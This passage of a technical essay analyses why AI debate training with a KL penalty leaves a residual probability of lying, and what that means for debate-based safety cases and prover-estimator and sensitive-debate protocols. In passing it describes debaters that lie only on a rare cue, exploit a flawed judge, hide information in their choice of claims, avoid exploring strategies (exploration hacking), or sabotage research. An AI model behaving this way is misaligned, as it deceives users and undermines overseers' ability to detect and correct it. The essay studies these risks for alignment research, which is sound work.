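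They connect this concentration to sudden drops in accuracy late in training, which they observed in Qwen and Phi models without a penalty and with either of these two. To prevent the drops, they add a term that balances the growth of several solution methods. Qwen3-4B trained with this term scored 56.7% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% when trained with a KL penalty. The term is a KL divergence with the fixed distribution first, as in KL(ρ‖π), so it preserves useful strategies through the same property that preserved lies in the example above. However, it counts only correct solutions, and a debate trainer often cannot tell which solutions are correct.

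*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also uses alternative penalties to preserve diversity, and gives different treatment to questions the reference model answers well and those it answers poorly. A debate trainer could likewise choose a penalty for each group of questions, if there were a reliable way to sort them.

### Removing rare answers from the reference

A trainer could keep the same penalty and instead set any reference probability below some cutoff to zero. The optimal policy would then exclude those answers too. In the example with subtle lies, a cutoff of 2% would remove all five and reduce lying at β = 0.1 from 2.4% to 0.13%, provided the honest answers are above the cutoff. The same cutoff would also remove the exploit in the table above.

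The cutoff removes rare true answers as well as rare lies. Suppose the reference gives the true answer to a difficult question only 1% of the time. With a margin of 0.5 and β = 0.1, ordinary training raises that to 60%, but a 2% cutoff sets it to zero, where it stays. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the extreme case, in which the reference never succeeds at a task and the optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference itself. Common misconceptions are probable enough to pass any reasonable cutoff. The method works best where the reference is already mostly right, and it sacrifices exploration everywhere else.

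### Choosing the most likely answer

A user can also take the debater's most likely answer instead of a random sample, without changing the training. If the only options are one truth and one lie, this reduces any lying probability below one half to zero and raises any probability above one half to one.

With more answers, the user has to group them by meaning before picking the most likely. If five honest wordings have a probability of 14% each and one lie has 30%, the lie is the most likely single answer, although the debater is honest 70% of the time. Picking the most likely token at each step can also select a lie. If all the lies begin with the same word and have a total probability of 40%, while the honest answers begin with two different words at 30% each, this procedure always produces a lie.

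Majority voting over several samples approaches the same result gradually. In the proposer–critic game at β = 0.1, the proposer lies 5.7% of the time. The majority of five independent samples would be false 0.17% of the time, and the majority of eleven would be false about once in 80,000 votes.

But the judge can favor the truth and voting can still make lies more frequent. Suppose the reference lies 70% of the time, the margin is 0.05 and β is 0.1. Training lowers the probability of lying to 59%, which is an improvement but still a majority. With five samples the vote is false 66% of the time, with 25 about 81%, and with 101 about 96%. Voting between a truth and a lie helps only if

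Δ/β > log( ρ(lie)/ρ(truth) ),

which is the condition for the honest answer to hold more than half the probability. On this question, that requires a β below 0.059.

If the lies were all different, the honest answer could win with less than half the votes, for example with 41% against three lies with about 20% each. How often this happens depends on whether a model's wrong answers match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of fixed models on and off across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. After correction for multiple tests, weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

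*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, the accuracy of a vote over its samples falls to zero as the number of samples grows, while the chance that at least one sample is right rises to one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems it examined. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty could identify the questions on which to avoid voting.

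These experiments measure incorrect answers from models outside debate, so they show how voting fails but not how often debaters would lie. When used after training, greedy choice and voting do not restrict exploration, but they remove variety from the answers and do not protect against a flawed judge. In the exploit example at β = 0.02, the exploit has a probability of 73%, so greedy choice always selects it.

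### Training directly against bad answers

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find rare bad answers, which ordinary training seldom samples. This model learns to sample low-reward responses that the main model might still give, and an extra term in training then lowers their probability.

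They first tested this without a KL penalty on DistilGPT2, a small language model, using a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens. This let them calculate the exact probability of an output containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while their method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. They then added a KL penalty and trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters. At low rates of very badly scored outputs, their method achieved a better penalized reward than ordinary training.

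The KL penalty still prevents an exact zero. With exact gradients, the combined update balances at

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( ( u(y) − αw(y) )/β ),

where α is the weight of the extra term and w(y) is how many times more often the second model gives the answer than the debater does. In effect, the extra term widens the margin. If the second model gives the lie 7.4 times as often as the debater does, and the truth about equally often, an α of 0.05 adds 0.32 to the margin. In the running example, lying then falls from 0.17% to about 0.007%.

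In debate, the reward would come from the judge, so the second model would search for answers that the judge rejects and would find blatant lies. A lie that scores as highly as the truth would be treated the same as the truth, and an exploit that scores higher would become slightly more common.

The second model also roughly doubles the computation per step, so Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues gave the main model half as many updates as in ordinary training. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, their method did much worse than ordinary training with twice the updates. The second model has to keep exploring for new kinds of bad output, which becomes harder when the main model rarely produces any. They also warn that a capable model trained to give harmful outputs would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it.

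### Lowering β gradually

A trainer could start with a high β, which keeps the debater's answers varied, and lower it step by step toward zero. If the debater adapts fully to each change, its final probability of lying depends only on the final β. That probability goes to zero if the judge scores the truth above every falsehood. Otherwise, the trainer has to stop at the β that minimizes lying, and some lying remains.

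A weak penalty can also make training very slow. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the reference gives the best answer at least one time in six. Simple policy-gradient training first makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward. Lowering β slowly enough for the debater to stay near each successive optimum would avoid the problem, but it would take many more steps at the higher values of β.

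Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead keep the penalty β strong and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the current policy. After t rounds, each solved exactly, the debater has the same policy as after a single round with penalty β/t, so it has the same residual probability of lying and the same exploits.

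## What a small lying probability means for safety guarantees

At any positive β, a trainer who uses the usual KL penalty cannot guarantee that a debater never lies. The trainer can still guarantee that it rarely lies, and the most detailed proposal for using debate in a safety argument requires only that.

### A safety case that tolerates errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

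The argument rests on four claims. The first is that debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. The second is that in any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit ε. The fourth is that an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

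The last claim is plausible only where stakes are low, meaning a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage takes some number Z of bad actions. Since developers cannot tell where the judge fails, their sketch treats every error as if a hostile and competent system had chosen it, and they consider how likely Z errors are before the next reset. The argument fails where one bad action could be catastrophic, because further training corrects an error only after it has happened.

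Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so lies and honest mistakes both count toward the same error limit. Suppose a developer tolerates errors in 1% of cases. In the earlier example with easy, medium and hard questions, the debater lies 0.57% of the time at β = 0.1, which leaves 0.43% for all other errors. Training during deployment does not reduce the lying rate if it uses the same penalty, because the optimal policy does not change.

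Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, even without a KL penalty. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them.

### How far a regularized equilibrium is from the original one

A regularized equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the unpenalized game. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied game-playing programs with a KL penalty toward a reference policy that imitates people. They proved that in a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can gain more than β log(1/ρ_min) by deviating, where ρ_min is the reference policy's probability for its rarest action. With two answers, a reference policy that lies 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.16. The bound is useless for a language model,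 because if the rarest answer has a probability of one in a trillion, the same β gives a bound of 2.8, while rewards range only from zero to one.

A tighter bound follows from the definition of the optimum. Because the debater's policy π maximizes reward minus penalty, switching to another policy π′ can raise its reward by at most

β ( KL(π′‖ρ) − KL(π‖ρ) ).

Let π′ be the perfectly honest policy. In the running example, with a margin of 0.5, the divergence from the reference is 0.223 for π′ and 0.213 for the debater's policy, so the debater could gain at most 0.0010 by never lying (the exact gain is 0.0008). Dividing this bound by the margin gives a lying probability of at most 0.20%, close to the true 0.17%.

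That last step depends on the margin, and it fails when margins differ between questions. In the three-class example, a debater that lied on every hard question and no others would lose only 0.0005 of expected reward. By the usual measure, it would be closer to equilibrium than the debater in the previous paragraph. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the equilibrium would not mislead the judge on purpose, but a debater that is near it in reward can still lie where the judge barely rewards honesty. A safety case therefore needs a limit on errors that holds within the hard class as well as overall.

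### Prover-estimator debate and its guarantee on average

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes a particular protocol, designed to fix a weakness in earlier forms of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. In those earlier forms, one debater splits its argument into subclaims and the opponent picks one to attack. Suppose the first debater claims that a large number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not, but they may both be unable to find a factor. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that some subclaim is false but loses because it cannot tell which one.

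*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent an easier job. The prover still splits its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only estimates how probable each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a probability of 99%, and the prover gains almost nothing by betting against it. After several levels, a human judges what is left.

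The guarantee requires arguments that small errors are unlikely to overturn. An argument has sensitivity s if its conclusion has at most an s% chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a 1% chance. For the claim that most studies support a drug, s is 4 if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If only 50 of 99 do, a single error is enough and s is 50. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined this condition incorrectly, and the 2026 revision corrects the main theorem.

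For arguments with d levels, the theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5c of questions correctly in every equilibrium where neither side can gain more than c/s^(d+1). The trainer chooses c, and in these equilibria the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator replies to it. With s = 4, three levels and c = 1%, the prover is right on over 95% of questions, provided that neither side can gain more than about 0.00004 and that suitable arguments exist for all but about one question in 25,600.

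The guarantee is an average over questions, so the remaining 5% could include every hard question in the three-class example. It constrains a class that makes up 1% of questions only if c is below 0.2%. A trainer who could pick out the hard questions could instead train on them alone, since the theorem holds for any distribution of questions.

A KL penalty worsens the problem because the guaranteed reward for honesty is small. In this example, a prover that is always right may earn as little as 1/256, or about 0.004, more than one that is always wrong. If the prover chooses between one true and one false answer with a margin of 0.004, training at β = 0.1 would reduce the probability of the false answer only from 20% to 19.4%. Reducing it to 1% would require a β of about 0.0012. The real margin may be larger than the guaranteed one, but a safety case could not assume that it is.

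### A protocol that favors honesty on each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then calculates the argument's sensitivity, known in complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit s, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge it.

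If the proposer's answer is wrong, at least one of its subclaims must be wrong too, and the critic draws a wrong one with probability at least 1/s. Over d levels, a false answer therefore loses with probability at least 1/s^d, while an honest proposer with a suitable argument always wins. On each question, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The prover-estimator theorem shows only that, for each dishonest prover, some estimator does well against it on average.

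Dominance determines the sign of the margin, but the residual lying probability depends on the margin's size. With s = 4 and three levels, one run guarantees a margin of only 1/64. The trainer can raise this margin by repeating the debate and rewarding the proposer only if it wins every run. The table uses the odds formula with a false mass of 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| Runs per question | Guaranteed margin | Debater lies at most |
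|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 17.6% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5.5% |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.0017% |
| No limit | 1 | 0.0011% |

More runs cannot reduce the debater's probability of lying below the value in the last row, because the margin cannot exceed the range of rewards. But if 64 runs raised the margin on hard questions from 0.05 to 0.64, the probability of lying on them would fall from 38% to 0.17%. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use fundamentally fewer than about s^d queries if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers queries.

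The table assumes that the critic follows the protocol, which a KL penalty makes less certain. Against an honest proposer the critic loses whatever it does, so when lies are rare it gains almost nothing by following the protocol, and the penalty pulls it back to its reference policy. If it followed the protocol in only 80% of cases, the margin at 64 runs could drop to 0.51 and lying could rise to 0.16%. The same loop appears in the proposer–critic game, but here a program could solve the problem by playing the critic, since the critic only has to solve an optimization problem and draw at random, without knowing which subclaims are false.

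Close calls are a harder problem. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do. An honest proposer reports 50 and loses at once, because its argument is too sensitive. A dishonest one answers "no" and reports only 30. That answer would be overturned only if 20 of the 69 studies it lists as unsupportive were misreported, so its sensitivity is about 3.5 and it passes the check. The critic then has a 29% chance of drawing one of the 20 misreported studies, so the lie goes undetected in a single run 71% of the time. Over ten runs that falls to 3%, but the honest answer still gets no reward, so the margin is close to zero and the debater lies about as often as its reference. Relying on the debate's verdict is safe, because no answer is accepted, but someone who skips the debate and takes the debater's answer doesn't have that protection.

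A debate can also do harm even when its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can convey information about an unrelated matter through its choice among acceptable claims, without reducing its chance of winning.

### When trained debaters do not reach the equilibrium

These theorems describe equilibria, and the one attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate did not come close to an equilibrium. For a 2026 AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with three debates per question, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. The estimator was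 updated after every round using the judged subclaims. The prover, the only player with a KL penalty, was updated every fifth round, at most about 20 times in total.

The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near one half of being true.

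Guan and Hou conclude that a model may not be able to learn from incentives that are good in equilibrium, and they call the failure structural. The limitations they list suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the models were small, the debates shallow and the verdicts noisy. The flat divergence means that the prover hardly moved from its reference policy, so the runs tested neither the honest equilibrium nor the regularized one. The runs do show that a safety case cannot simply assume its first claim.

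A training curve that levels off cannot show how much lying is left, because with a KL penalty, returns would also diminish at the regularized equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues would count diminishing returns as evidence that training has reached at least a local equilibrium. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, accuracy did level off, but below the accuracy of training on true answers, and they have no detailed explanation of why.

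### A thousand decisions

In the running example, the debater lies 0.168% of the time. If its decisions are independent, the chance of at least one lie in 1,000 decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.00168)^1000, or about 81%. The expected number of lies is 1.7.

Correlation between decisions doesn't change the expected number of lies, but it changes how likely they are to occur together. Suppose the decisions come in ten groups of 100, and each group is either entirely honest or entirely false. The chance of any lie falls to 1.7%, but a single failure produces 100 lies. Correlation therefore reduces the risk if one lie is enough for disaster, but increases it if sabotage takes ten bad actions, as in the low-stakes argument. Independent decisions reach ten lies in about one in 95,000 runs, and grouped decisions in about one in 60. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues reset the data center between tasks,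 though they warn that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

Differences between questions create another kind of correlation. In the three-class example, a user who asks 1,000 easy questions has a 3.7% chance of receiving at least one lie, while a user who asks 1,000 hard questions should expect about 380 lies.

A rare behavior can appear when a model is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it answered harmfully on 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered harmfully at least once on 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. None of these models was a debater, and harmful compliance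 is not lying, but the gap shows how much a test with one answer per question can miss.

For 95% confidence that the lying rate is below 0.17%, a tester would need about 1,800 independent answers without a lie. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they draw them from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweight the results. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test set to those expected among 100,000, which suits risks concentrated in a few questions. Both approaches need a way to recognize the bad output, which a tester lacks on questions where only debate can expose a lie. Results for one wording may also not hold for another, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rephrasing could change the probability of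 harm by orders of magnitude.

### Whether the residue counts as lying

On one reading, the remaining probability of lying is random error inherited from the reference policy. The debater gains no reward from these lies, and the same formula describes players in economic models who make mistakes. Nothing in the model links one false answer to the next, so the lies would not form a plan. A low-stakes safety case can tolerate such errors.

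On the other reading, the cause of a lie does not matter to the person who receives the answer. A statement that is false, and that the debater internally represents as false, is dishonest under the definition used here, even if chance selected it. The remaining lies are also spread unevenly. The overall rate is 0.57%, but in one class of answers 38% are lies, and a user who sees only the overall rate cannot know that a particular answer belongs to that class.

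The first reading also depends on the lies being random, which the training reward only weakly enforces. A debater that lies at the same overall rate of 0.17%, but always and only in response to some rare cue, would earn the same expected reward as the optimal debater. Its penalty would be only 0.0012 larger per decision at β = 0.1. An observed lying rate that matches the odds formula would therefore not show that the lies are uncoordinated, so the worst-case assumption of Buhl and colleagues is safer.

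If the lies are random, asking again exposes many of them. On a hard question with a 38% chance of a lie, five independent answers would disagree about 90% of the time, warning the user. But a debater that lies in response to a cue or has learned an exploit would repeat the same falsehood. Disagreement is also an imperfect warning, as the voting experiments described earlier showed, and it comes too late if someone has already acted on the first answer. A safety case can therefore treat the remaining lies as ordinary errors if answers can be sampled again before use and there is separate evidence that the lies are independent. If either condition is missing, it should count each lie as deliberate.
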